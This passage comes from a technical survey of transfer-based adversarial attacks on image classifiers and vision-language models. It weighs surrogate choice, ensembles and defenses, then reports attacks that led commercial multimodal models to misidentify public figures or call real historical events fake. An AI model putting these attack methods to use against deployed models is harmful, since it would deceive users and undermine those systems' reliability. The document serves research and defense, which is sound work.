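| SAM and input gradient penalty | 0.153 | 58.2% | 95.5% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

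At the smaller budget, better-aligned surrogates mostly gave more successful attacks, as the formula predicts. The input gradient penalty is the exception. It shrinks the surrogate's gradient, but the gradient's size cancels in the formula, and the penalty barely changed the cosine at the original image. Yet success rose from 42.3% to 55.6% at the smaller budget and from 71.4% to 93.2% at the larger one. This is likely because these attacks take many steps. A smoother surrogate's gradient turns less along the way, so its initial alignment probably lasts longer.

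The correlations across all their surrogates fit this reading. For the four CIFAR-10 targets, as the budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation between success and cosine fell from 0.86–0.92 to 0.59–0.82, while the correlation between success and smoothness rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. Together, cosine and smoothness accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in success across both datasets, depending on the target and budget. The surrogate's accuracy was only weakly related to success, although nearly all of the surrogates were accurate.

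One of their comparisons is hard to explain with any account based on the gradient at the original image. When the target had been trained with Mixup, the gradients of a Mixup surrogate had an average cosine similarity of 0.160 with the target's, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate. Yet attacks made with the ordinary surrogate fooled the target more often, 69% of the time against 54%. Mixup made most of the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, which may be why the better starting direction didn't help.

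### Are simple surrogates better?

Zhang and colleagues found that the smoothest surrogate isn't always the best, although Demontis and colleagues' results seem to support simply using the most strongly regularized one available. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat the input gradient penalty in 23 of 24 comparisons, even though the penalty gave smoother models. On ImageNette, the penalty did better in 21 of 24.

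The rule finds even less support in a large study of commercial vision services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* by Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022). According to Zhang and colleagues, that study concluded that the properties of surrogates interact so chaotically that a good one can be found only by trial and error. It also found no strong correlation between attack success and either adversarial training or data augmentation.

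Zhang and colleagues dispute this. They used the earlier study's code to test their own ImageNette surrogates on three services. The table shows untargeted success rates at 8/255, then at 16/255.

| Surrogate | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4% / 13.4% | 30.0% / 53.8% | 18.6% / 52.2% |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1 | 9.6% / 24.0% | 38.2% / 60.4% | 35.0% / 82.6% |
| Adversarially trained, budget 5 | 7.8% / 16.0% | 22.2% / 53.4% | 15.6% / 60.0% |
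| Trained with Mixup | 8.6% / 10.8% | 20.4% / 39.6% | 12.4% / 33.8% |
| Trained with Cutmix | 8.0% / 10.8% | 19.4% / 35.0% | 12.4% / 29.2% |

Both laboratory patterns appear here, most clearly on Alibaba's service. But on Amazon's, at the smaller budget, the choice of surrogate hardly mattered. A study that pooled mild adversarial training, which helps transfer, with strong adversarial training, which hurts it, would also find only a weak correlation. The studies may therefore disagree mainly about whether the results give a usable rule, and less about the results themselves.

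Demontis and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also disagree about what makes a model simple. Demontis and colleagues compared versions of the same kind of classifier with different regularization, and linked complexity to V, the variation in the surrogate's loss when they retrained it. Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothness amounts to low complexity in this sense, because a smoother loss has room for fewer peaks, so an attack's result should vary less. That doesn't hold in general, because the direction of a perfectly smooth model's gradient can still depend mostly on its training sample. With the loss that Demontis and colleagues used, a linear SVM has no curvature at all, yet their weakly regularized linear SVMs were high-complexity surrogates with poorly aligned gradients.

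A surrogate's depth made little difference in the tests that Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*. They generated attacks on ordinary ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. The attacks caused error rates of 48.6%, 50.6% and 49.9% on DenseNet-121, and averages of 31.3%, 31.2% and 29.9% over the seven targets that weren't ResNets. A shallower network isn't necessarily smoother or less dependent on its training sample, so advice to regularize a surrogate is little help in choosing its depth.

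### Ensembles and model alignment

Attacking an ensemble is the most direct way to average out the parts of the gradient that are specific to one model, and it made the targeted attacks of Liu and colleagues transfer much better. But most evidence on ensembles consists of success rates rather than measurements of gradient alignment. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* measured gradient cosines with unseen target models, but its averages are no higher than some of those Liu and colleagues found between single networks.

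Adding surrogates can also make an attack worse. Zhang and colleagues started with surrogates trained with SAM on CIFAR-10, then built ensembles by fine-tuning a trained network at a high learning rate and saving checkpoints along the way. With ordinary fine-tuning, the success rate against VGG-16 at 4/255 fell from 65.0% for the single network to 57.2% for the ensemble. With SAM fine-tuning, the ensemble reached 69.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning probably added more noise specific to each member than averaging could remove.

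Zhang and colleagues speculate that SAM works a little like an ensemble. Because it favors weights whose neighbors also have low loss, a single network may behave like an average over many similar ones. This would explain why SAM increased the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients for every kind of target they tried.

Ma and colleagues developed model alignment to get the benefit of a second model without attacking it. They fine-tuned a surrogate for one pass through the training data to bring its predicted probabilities closer to those of another network, the witness. They tested attacks on images that both the surrogate and the target had classified correctly. Aligning a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 raised the target's error rate from 50.6% to 78.5% for DenseNet-121 and from 43.5% to 67.9% for VGG-19, but only from 18.9% to 20.5% for a ViT-B/16 transformer.

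They suggest that the surrogate learns to rely on patterns the witness also uses, and that it becomes smoother because the witness's probabilities are less extreme than the original labels. Their measurements support both explanations.

| | ResNet-50 before | ResNet-50 after |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the ResNet-18 witness | 0.043 | 0.096 |
| Size of the surrogate's gradient | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Largest curvature | 4.16 | 1.25 |

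The fall in gradient size can't improve transfer by itself. The doubled cosine could, since it would halve the budget needed on a linear target. But Ma and colleagues report the cosine only between the surrogate and the witness it was trained to imitate, so their figures don't show how much of the improvement carries over to networks that took no part in the training.

Smoothing doesn't fully explain the effect of alignment, because the effect also depends on the choice of witness. Aligning the ResNet-50 with a ViT-B/16 lowered the error rate by 12.8 points on DenseNet-121 and by 1.1 points even on ViT-B/16 targets. In the opposite direction, aligning a ViT-B/16 surrogate with a DenseNet-121 raised the error rate on a smaller transformer, ViT-T/16, from 36.4% to 83.8%. Ma and colleagues suggest that transformers can adopt the features of convolutional networks more easily than convolutional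 networks can adopt those of transformers.

Data augmentation may be another reason. The transformers were trained with Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, but alignment used only simple cropping and flipping. If those augmentations reduce gradient similarity, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a transformer surrogate could improve partly by unlearning their effects, and a convolutional surrogate could pick up those effects from a transformer witness. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial examples from a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch with SAM fooled DenseNet-121 on 69.9% of images, compared with 37.6% for the standard version, which was trained with heavy augmentation. The two models also differed in pretraining, so augmentation may not account for the whole gap.

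Using more witnesses helped little. Averaged over ten targets, the ResNet-50 gained 17.8 points with one ResNet-18 witness and 19.6 with four. Independent noise in each witness was therefore probably not the main obstacle, and averaging four networks with the same architecture can't remove what they have in common.

Attacking the aligned ResNet-50 alone also worked better on DenseNet-121 than attacking an ensemble of a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18, with error rates of 92.5% and 85.4% respectively. On ViT-B/16, the ensemble attack caused an error rate of only 10.9%, lower than attacks on either of its members alone. If the two ResNets share patterns that the transformer lacks, that would explain why averaging them didn't help on ViT-B/16, but not why it made the attack weaker.

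### Flat maxima

An attacker can also keep the surrogate unchanged and look for adversarial examples on a broad plateau of its loss instead of a narrow peak. If the target's loss has a similar shape but its peaks are slightly displaced, an example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the target's peak entirely, while one on a plateau is more likely to still have a high loss on the target.

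*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two measures of flatness around an adversarial example. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest fall in the surrogate's loss within a small neighborhood, and first-order flatness is the neighborhood's radius times the largest gradient in it. Lower values mean a flatter region. The paper argues that attacks using only one measure can end at points that look flat but have steep drops nearby, which it calls deceptive flatness, and proposes an attack that combines the two.

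If an attack could calculate first-order flatness exactly, deceptive flatness couldn't occur inside the neighborhood, because the loss can't fall by more than the largest gradient there times the distance. Deceptive flatness must therefore come from checking too few points or too small a neighborhood.

With an Inception v3 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, 91.9% of the combined attack's adversarial examples fooled DenseNet-121, compared with 87.3% for an earlier attack based on first-order flatness and 69.5% for one based on zeroth-order flatness. On ViT-B/16, the rates were 56.7%, 50.7% and 23.7%, respectively.

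Flatness itself probably did not produce the gain. The attack's first version, which followed the combined objective directly, was much less effective, so the final version also adds the surrogate's gradients at three other nearby points. The flatness terms have so little weight that all four gradients count equally to within 0.2%, so in practice the attack averages the surrogate's gradient over a neighborhood.

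*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* found that averaging of this kind raised the cosine with the target's gradient, so better alignment could explain the results without flat peaks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* doesn't test this explanation, because it reports loss surfaces and success rates but no cosines between the surrogate's and target's gradients. Its theoretical bound doesn't separate flatness from alignment either. The bound adds the flatness of the surrogate's loss to the largest nearby difference between the two models' losses, and that difference includes the effect of any misalignment between their gradients.

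## Can a defender reduce transfer by changing the models' gradients?

Under the first-order formula, a transfer attack raises the target's loss by εSR. The attacker sets the budget ε, but a defender can lower S by training the target to have a smaller gradient, or lower R by training it to have a gradient that points away from those of likely surrogates. A smaller gradient helps against every kind of attack but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Lowering R alone does little against an attacker who can compute the target's gradient, and there is less evidence about how well it works against transfer attackers who know about the defense.

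### Shrinking the target's gradient

Gradient regularization adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the training loss. This makes the model's loss change more slowly with the input, but the model fits the data somewhat less well. Adversarial training has a similar effect because it penalizes a rise in loss that is, to first order, the training budget times S.

A plain gradient penalty measures the gradient only at the training images, so a model can lower the penalty just by becoming more confident. When we multiplied the weights of the original four-pixel classifier by 10, the gradient at the image shrank, but the largest gradient within 0.1 per pixel of that image grew from an ℓ2 size of 1.66 to 23.1. Adversarial training would penalize this change, because the highest loss among nearby images rises from 0.74 to 1.31.

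The loss of accuracy can be large. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zimmer and Karame, an ordinary network classified 95% of clean images correctly but none under a transfer attack with a budget of 8/255. An adversarially trained network classified 86% of clean images correctly and 69% under the attack. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, put the usual loss at 10% to 20%.

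Newer and larger networks lose less accuracy. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested an adversarially trained network with 356 million parameters. It correctly classified 93.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 74.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A network with 11 million parameters scored 84.1% and 42.4%.

### Turning the gradient away from one surrogate

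Jalwana and colleagues tried to lower R directly by training a network with a penalty on the cosine between its gradient and that of a fixed reference network with the same architecture.

| Network | Cosine with the reference, without and with the penalty | Accuracy, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 / 0.007 | 90.5% / 86.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.134 / 0.002 | 91.4% / 88.0% |
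| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.151 / 0.003 | 92.5% / 87.0% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.522 / 0.002 | 58.1% / 53.2% |

They report that the penalty made VGG-11 55.8% more robust to an iterative attack that could change each pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range, but made the smaller ResNet only 22.4% more robust and the larger one 17.4%. They suggest that the ResNets benefited less because their skip connections help attacks transfer. The ResNets' gradients were also already less aligned, so the penalty had less alignment to remove.

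A gradient that is perpendicular to one surrogate's isn't necessarily perpendicular to another's. In the picture of shared and private parts, the target can reduce its cosine with the reference to zero by dropping the shared part, which would protect it against every surrogate, or by keeping the shared part and adding a component that points against the reference's private part. If all the cosines start at 0.38, as for VGG-11, the second solution only lowers the cosine with any other surrogate to 0.34.

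Attacks from three other architectures also fooled the penalized VGG-16 less often than an ordinary one, so the network probably didn't rely only on the second solution. But those surrogates were trained without the penalty. An attacker who knew about the defense could train surrogates with it, and their gradients might align better with the target's.

### Ensembles with diverse gradients

A defender who doesn't want to guess the attacker's surrogate can train several models together so that their gradients point in different directions, then average their scores. An example that fools one model should then be less likely to fool the others.

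Perpendicular gradients alone give an ensemble limited protection. If N linear models have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the gradient of their average score is 1/√N times as long as each model's own. A white-box attacker therefore needs √N times the budget needed against one model, or about 1.7 times for three models. Raising the required budget tenfold would take 100 models.

The method in *TRS* combines diversity with a penalty on gradient size. For each pair of models, it adds this to the training loss:

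λₐ |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b max (‖∇ℓ₁(x̂)‖₂ + ‖∇ℓ₂(x̂)‖₂)

The first term is the absolute cosine between the two models' gradients at the training image x. The second term takes a maximum over all points x̂ within a small ℓ∞ distance of x, using an iterative search to look for the point where the gradients are largest. The weights λₐ and λ_b balance the terms. Training averages this penalty over all pairs of models and adds it to their average cross-entropy loss.

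Without the absolute value, the first term would be smallest at a cosine of −1, where any small change that helped one model would hurt the other. *TRS* describes this as contradictory rather than diverse. With more than two models, it's also impossible for every pair to have a cosine of −1. For three models, the average pairwise cosine can't go below −0.5. The absolute cosine is smallest when the gradients are perpendicular, which is possible for every pair as long as there are no more models than pixels.

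The second term is meant to make the models smoother. If no gradient near an image is longer than B, any two gradients there differ by at most 2B. The term also directly limits the damage from attacks, because a perturbation of length r that stays in the neighborhood can't raise the loss by more than Br. So if the term improves robustness, the reason may not be reduced transfer between the models.

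The table shows 2021 results for robust accuracy, the share of test images that each ensemble still classified correctly under a 50-step white-box attack on the whole ensemble. ADP, GAL and DVERGE are earlier methods for training diverse ensembles, and GAL also penalizes the cosine between gradients.

| Training method | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 |
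|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 4.5% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 4.1% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 69.2% | 28.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine term and plain gradient penalty | 73.4% | 30.2% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full loss | 93.0% | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine term alone was useless against this attack. But against a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.02, the ensemble trained with only the cosine term kept 56.1% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the ensemble trained with the full loss. The cosine term probably made the gradient at the original image less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples nearby. ADP shows the same pattern, with 58.8% accuracy under the one-step attack and 0.1% under the 50-step attack.

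On MNIST, most of the improvement came from penalizing gradient size, first at the image and then around it. *TRS* reports that both terms of the full loss matter and that the smoothness term contributes slightly more. The results on CIFAR-10 are much weaker, even at a small budget of 0.02 (about 5/255).

White-box attacks test a defense against an attacker who knows it. The transfer tests in *TRS* were easier in this respect, because the attacker used ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models as surrogates. An attack on an image counted as successful if any of 18 attempts worked. The full method kept over 85% accuracy on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.06, it kept just over 25%, while the other ensembles were below 6%.

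### Choosing a filter at random

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, apply gradient diversity to filters instead of whole models. They place four small trainable filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier and choose one at random for each prediction. Each filter adds a small learned correction to the image. They train the filters to keep the classifier accurate on the filtered images and to resist attacks computed on the classifier alone, with a penalty on the squared cosine between the gradients that pass through different filters.

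The paper's theory bounds the success of transfer between filters in proportion to the squared cosine. This is too optimistic, because the rise in loss in the first-order formula is proportional to the cosine itself. At a cosine of 0.1, a transfer attack does a tenth of the white-box damage, rather than the hundredth that the squared cosine would imply.

A ViT-B/16 classifier had an accuracy of 80.5% on clean images and 71% to 77% on examples that an attacker with a budget of 4/255 had computed through a different filter. Inception-v3's accuracy fell further, from 81.0% to between 43% and 64%.

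Guesmi and Shafique also tested attackers who knew about the filters and averaged the gradient over several random draws. With five draws per step, ResNet-v2 kept 53.8% accuracy when the filters were trained with the cosine penalties and 3.7% when they were trained without them. The penalties helped only against attackers who took the filters into account, since both versions kept about 76% accuracy when the attacker ignored them.

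That protection weakened as the attacker averaged more draws, as these results for ViT-B/16 show.

| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Even 20 draws may not be the strongest attack, because with only four filters an attacker can run all of them and compute the average gradient exactly. If the four gradients were perpendicular and equally long, their average would have a cosine of 0.5 with each one, so to first order the defense would only double the budget the attacker needs. Guesmi and Shafique also report that ResNet-v2 kept 60.2% accuracy against an attack that replaces the filters' gradients with an approximation. Since the filters are differentiable, the approximation only makes the attack weaker.

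### Defending against transfer or against queries

Lowering the learning rate can also make a target's gradient less aligned with those of surrogates. Zimmer and Karame tested the same targets against an attack that queries the target up to 500 times and uses the scores it returns. This attack doesn't need a surrogate, so poor alignment doesn't protect against it.

| Target | Learning rate | Accuracy on clean images | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
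|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Three networks trained on separate data, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Three networks trained on separate data, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| One network, ImageNet | 0.1 | 69% | 11% | 34% |
| One network, ImageNet | 0.001 | 47% | 20% | 12% |

In every pair, the lower learning rate helped against transfer attacks but hurt against query attacks. On ImageNet, it was a poor choice even for a defender who cared only about transfer, because it raised accuracy under attack by 9 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 22.

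A search over 100 combinations of settings found better compromises. For a single CIFAR-10 network, the best one kept 87% accuracy on clean images, 51% under transfer attack and 30% under query attack. An ensemble of five networks trained on separate data reached 87%, 62% and 44%. Adversarial training did better against both attacks, at 69% and 68%, and its accuracy on clean images was one point lower. Tuning's advantage is that it takes little compute. The tuned networks needed an average of 41 passes through the data, while adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model.

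The transfer attack used ten surrogates, all trained with the default settings. An attacker who knew about the defense could train them with a low learning rate too. This wouldn't help much if a low learning rate mainly adds noise unique to the target's gradient, because no surrogate can reproduce that noise. But it could restore much of the transfer if a low learning rate leads networks to rely on a different set of shared patterns.

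### Do robust models share their remaining weaknesses?

Making every model more robust could both lower S and raise R. If training cut the target's gradient to a third of its size but tripled its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, white-box attacks would do a third as much damage as before, while transfer attacks would do the same amount.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found a pattern like this among ImageNet classifiers at a budget of 4/255. A standard iterative attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled that network on every image, but it fooled three other ordinary architectures on an average of only 2.8% of images. Among four adversarially trained networks, white-box attacks succeeded on 14% to 42% of images and transfer attacks on an average of 5.8%. The robust networks were much harder to attack directly, but attacks transferred between them about twice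 as often. The comparison uses only one ordinary surrogate, and 5.8% is still low. The paper's subtitle, "One Breach Exposes the Family", is too strong for these classifiers.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a similar tension when they limited networks' Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. Lower constants made each network more robust but increased the transfer rate between networks in an ensemble. They designed LOTOS to counteract this increase by making corresponding layers of different networks most sensitive to different directions.

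Part of that increase may come from how the transfer rate is measured rather than from better alignment. The rate counts only images on which the attack fooled the surrogate, and for a robust surrogate those may mostly be images that lie close to every model's decision boundary.

The strongest evidence of shared weaknesses concerns purifiers, which are meant to clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested eight, including blurring, JPEG compression and several that use diffusion models to remove noise. Without any attack, the purifiers caused errors on about 7% of images. An attack computed on the unprotected classifier raised this to an average of 16%. Computing the attack's gradient through a ninth purifier, a short diffusion process, raised it to 79%.

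Every system in this test used the same ResNet-50 after the purifier, so the surrogate and the target shared most of their computation. According to the paper, a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer. For example, attacks computed through a simple averaging filter fooled DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for attacks computed through the short diffusion process. The choice of purifier therefore matters, but success rates near 80% may still depend on the attacker having the exact classifier.

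### Using alignment to protect an image

Aligned gradients can also help a defender. If the owner of an image moves it against the surrogate's gradient, the formula changes sign:

Δℓ = −εSR

When R is positive, the change lowers the target's loss. An attacker who later obtains the image has to undo this reduction before causing an error. Changing the image in advance in this way is called preemptive defense.

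In the four-pixel example, reversing the surrogate's perturbation gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Adding this to the input raises the first target's score from 0.4 to 1.0, so a white-box attacker needs 2.5 times the ℓ2 budget to fool it. The second target's gradient has a negative cosine with the surrogate's, so its score falls from 1.1 to 0.8, making it easier to fool.

For a linear target, a white-box attack reduces the margin by εS, and a preemptive change with the same budget raises it by εSR. The preemptive change therefore cancels a fraction R of the attack's reduction.

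In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing*, Wang and colleagues use a separate classifier to choose the label and an adversarially trained network to supply the gradients. They first take a step that lowers the loss, then compute a step that would raise the loss and move the image in the opposite direction. At each step, they average the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image. The target can be a different network that the owner of the image has never seen.

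Protecting CIFAR-10 images for XCiT-L12, a robust transformer, worked better when the changes were computed on networks whose gradients aligned more closely with its own. Clean accuracy was 92.8% without protection. Changes computed on two ordinary networks, whose gradient cosines with XCiT-L12 were about 0.01, left it at 92.8% and 92.6%. Changes computed on three adversarially trained networks, with cosines of 0.21 to 0.49, raised it to between 95.0% and 95.3%. Some of that gain may come from the separate classifier, because the change pushes the image toward that classifier's label. If the label is wrong, the protection strengthens the error.

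Without protection, AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 lowered the transformer's accuracy by 34.9 points, from 92.8% to 57.9%. On images protected with the best-aligned network, it lowered accuracy by 19.1 points, from 95.3% to 76.2%. Protection made the drop 45% smaller, which is close to what we would expect from the cosine of 0.49, although accuracy need not fall in proportion to the margin.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and tried to undo it. This attacker applied the protection a second time, measured the change, and subtracted it from the protected image. For the network with 356 million parameters, protection had raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0% to 86.3%, and undoing it lowered accuracy to 76.2%. The attacker needed the gradients of the network that had computed the protection, and attackers who had to train a substitute for that network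 had limited success.

They call full access unrealistic because a user can keep the choice of network secret. But the network in their experiments was publicly available, and an attacker could try the public candidates one by one. The defense also fails for ordinary targets and protects only images treated in advance. It depends on robust models sharing sensitive directions, which also helps attacks transfer between them.

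## Does the account hold for large vision-language models?

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. The first-order expansion still applies to it because the derivation doesn't require a classification loss. Testing the account is harder because companies don't release the gradients of their commercial models. Outside researchers can measure how often attacks on these models succeed, but not how well the gradients align.

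### From a classification loss to image similarity

In most vision-language models, an encoder network turns the image into a list of numbers called a representation, which a language model then takes as input. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes the standard setting, in which attackers who can't access the target model use open image encoders as surrogates. They pick a second image and look for a perturbation to the first that makes the surrogate's representations of the two images more similar.

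Let z be an encoder's representation of the input x, u the same vector scaled to length 1, and v the representation of the chosen image, also scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is s = uᵀv, and its input gradient is

∇s = Jᵀ(v − su) / ‖z‖

where J holds the derivatives of z with respect to the pixels. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget moves along the surrogate's gradient ∇ŝ, so the target's similarity changes by

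Δs ≈ ε × ‖∇s‖ × cos(∇ŝ, ∇s)

This is εSR again, with similarity in place of loss. The surrogate's gradient size still cancels.

The two encoders can have different numbers of features, because both gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels. If the target's representation is a rotated copy of the surrogate's, all similarities are the same and R is 1. Stretching the representation unevenly can lower R. Suppose an image has three pixels with values (1, 0, 0), the chosen image is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), and the surrogate's representation is just the pixel values. If the target's encoder doubles the second value and halves the third, R falls to 0.66.

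*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which studies models that control robots, assumes that the target's features are a linear function of the surrogate's, plus a bounded error. The target's representation must then move at least as far as the surrogate's movement times the function's smallest stretching factor, minus the error. This guarantees that the target's representation moves, but not that it moves toward a chosen image.

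The gradient tends to shrink as the attack nears its goal, because the vector v − su has length √(1 − s²). Multiplying the encoder's outputs by 10 leaves ∇s unchanged, so its size doesn't have the scaling problem that made S misleading for classifiers.

The margin rule doesn't apply here because there is no fixed list of labels. The answer also depends on the question and on how the language model uses the representation. Researchers usually ask the target model to describe both images, then have another model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of about 0.5 or more counts as success. The encoder similarity in the formula is only a stand-in for that rating.

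### Alignment between open models

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* measured gradient cosines between four open models that match images with captions. Two were versions of CLIP, one with a transformer and one with a convolutional network. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, combine image and text information more closely.

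The paper computed perturbations on ordinary photographs and on images with almost no content, such as random noise. Both kinds fooled the CLIP transformer that supplied the gradients. On ALBEF and TCL, the perturbations from contentless images were less well aligned and transferred less well. They aligned and transferred better on the other CLIP model. This fits the first-order account and suggests that part of a gradient is specific to a family of models.

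The paper's attack estimates that part from contentless images and subtracts most of it. With ALBEF as the surrogate, the subtraction raised the success rate from 56.9% to 70.1% on the transformer version of CLIP and from 59.3% to 70.9% on the convolutional version. On TCL, which is more like ALBEF, the rate fell from 93.3% to 91.9%, perhaps because the subtraction removed something the two models share. The main text reports cosines only for uncorrected perturbations, so it doesn't show that better alignment caused the gains.

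### A proof that one step beats another

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* proves a theorem about a single gradient step. Its attack sorts the patches of the perturbed image and the chosen image into ten groups per image, then makes matching groups more similar. It matches the groups using optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the smallest total mismatch. The theorem compares a step that uses this pairing with one that gives all 100 pairs equal weight. The theorem makes three main assumptions.

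- Each group has one correct counterpart, and in the surrogate every wrong match has a cosine similarity at least Δ lower than the correct one.
- Making a correct pair more similar raises the target's score, and making a wrong pair more similar lowers it, with some allowance for error.
- The target's gradient is Lipschitz, which is the β-smoothness condition from earlier, and the step is small.

If the pairing is accurate enough, the optimal-transport step gives the target a higher score than the equal-weight step does. The proof adds up each pair's first-order effect on the target and allows for the largest error curvature could cause.

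The theorem depends mostly on its second assumption, which requires the surrogate's gradients for correct pairs to have a positive inner product with the target's gradient. That is the alignment we wanted to explain. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that either step raises the target's score. Suppose correct pairs raise the score at a rate of 1, wrong pairs lower it at a rate of 2, and optimal transport puts half of its weight on wrong pairs. The net rate is −0.5, compared with −1.7 for equal weights, so the better step still lowers the score.

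Nobody has checked these assumptions on the closed models, and the paper states that its proof doesn't establish them there. The first assumption concerns only the surrogates, which are open. With the paper's settings, Δ has to be above 0.26 even if the second assumption holds exactly, but the paper doesn't report the actual gaps.

The experiments don't test the theorem's comparison either. On 100 image pairs and six commercial models, removing the matching of groups lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 69.2%, but no version of the attack used equal weights. The attack also follows only the signs of the gradient, which requires a further condition. The experiments do show that the attack works as a whole. With a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 image pairs, it succeeded 67% to 82% of the time on the six models. In August 2026, it succeeded 56% to 81% of the time on five newer ones.

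### Is the surrogate-specific part high-frequency?

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the surrogate-specific part of the gradient lies mostly in high image frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Its attack filters the gradient before each step, weakening the highest frequencies most.

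We can write the proposal in terms of R. Split each gradient into perpendicular low- and high-frequency parts, marked L and H:

R = (ĝ_Lᵀg_L + ĝ_Hᵀg_H) / (‖ĝ‖‖g‖)

If the two high-frequency parts are unrelated, the second product is close to zero, and removing ĝ_H multiplies R by ‖ĝ‖/‖ĝ_L‖. If ĝ_H makes up half of the surrogate gradient's squared length, R rises by 41%. But if the target shares enough of the high-frequency part, removing ĝ_H lowers R.

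Yuan and colleagues don't measure these products. They take the claim about high frequencies from earlier work on prompt learning, and their own evidence is the filter's effect on success rates. On 1,000 image pairs, removing the filter lowered success from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Attack success depended a good deal on the strength of the filter. Averaged over six models, it was 62.8% with no filter, 60.5% with the weakest, 69.0% with the best and 53.5% with the strongest. If high frequencies were mostly noise, even the weakest filter should have helped a little. It instead lowered success by about two points, though that is within the reported variation between runs. The larger drop with the strongest filter suggests that the targets do respond to some of what it removes.

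Another of their results supports the same conclusion. Slightly blurring the finished images, which mainly weakens high frequencies, cut the attack's success rate on 100 image pairs from 43% to 3% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 29% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 55% to 22% on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack takes the sign of the filtered gradient, which restores some high frequencies, and its success on these models seems to depend on them. The filter appears to help on some models, but the explanation for this is still a conjecture.

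### Transfer to production models

Existing attack methods are enough to produce adversarial examples that transfer to commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran a standard iterative attack on several public CLIP encoders, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the resulting images on production models.

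In their largest test of recognition, they perturbed photographs of ten public figures so that the encoders would represent each person as each of the other nine. Four production models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of the 90 images, and named the chosen person in 22% to 54%. As on ImageNet, untargeted attacks succeeded more often than targeted ones, but the gap was much narrower. In another test, they perturbed photographs of eight well-documented historical events toward the phrase "fake news". Depending on the model, 37.5% to 100% of the answers called the event fake.

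The attacks also failed in several ways.

- With a budget of 4/255, almost no attack made a model name the chosen person.
- Images with prominent text resisted the attack. When the perturbation covered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model, probably because the models could still read the text.
- Long answers sometimes mentioned details of the chosen image, which could alert a user.
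- The perturbations were often visible, especially at high resolution.

We would expect this sharp dependence on budget if attacks have to cover a certain distance before the answer changes. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern on three commercial models, where average success rose from 4% at a budget of 4/255 to 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255.

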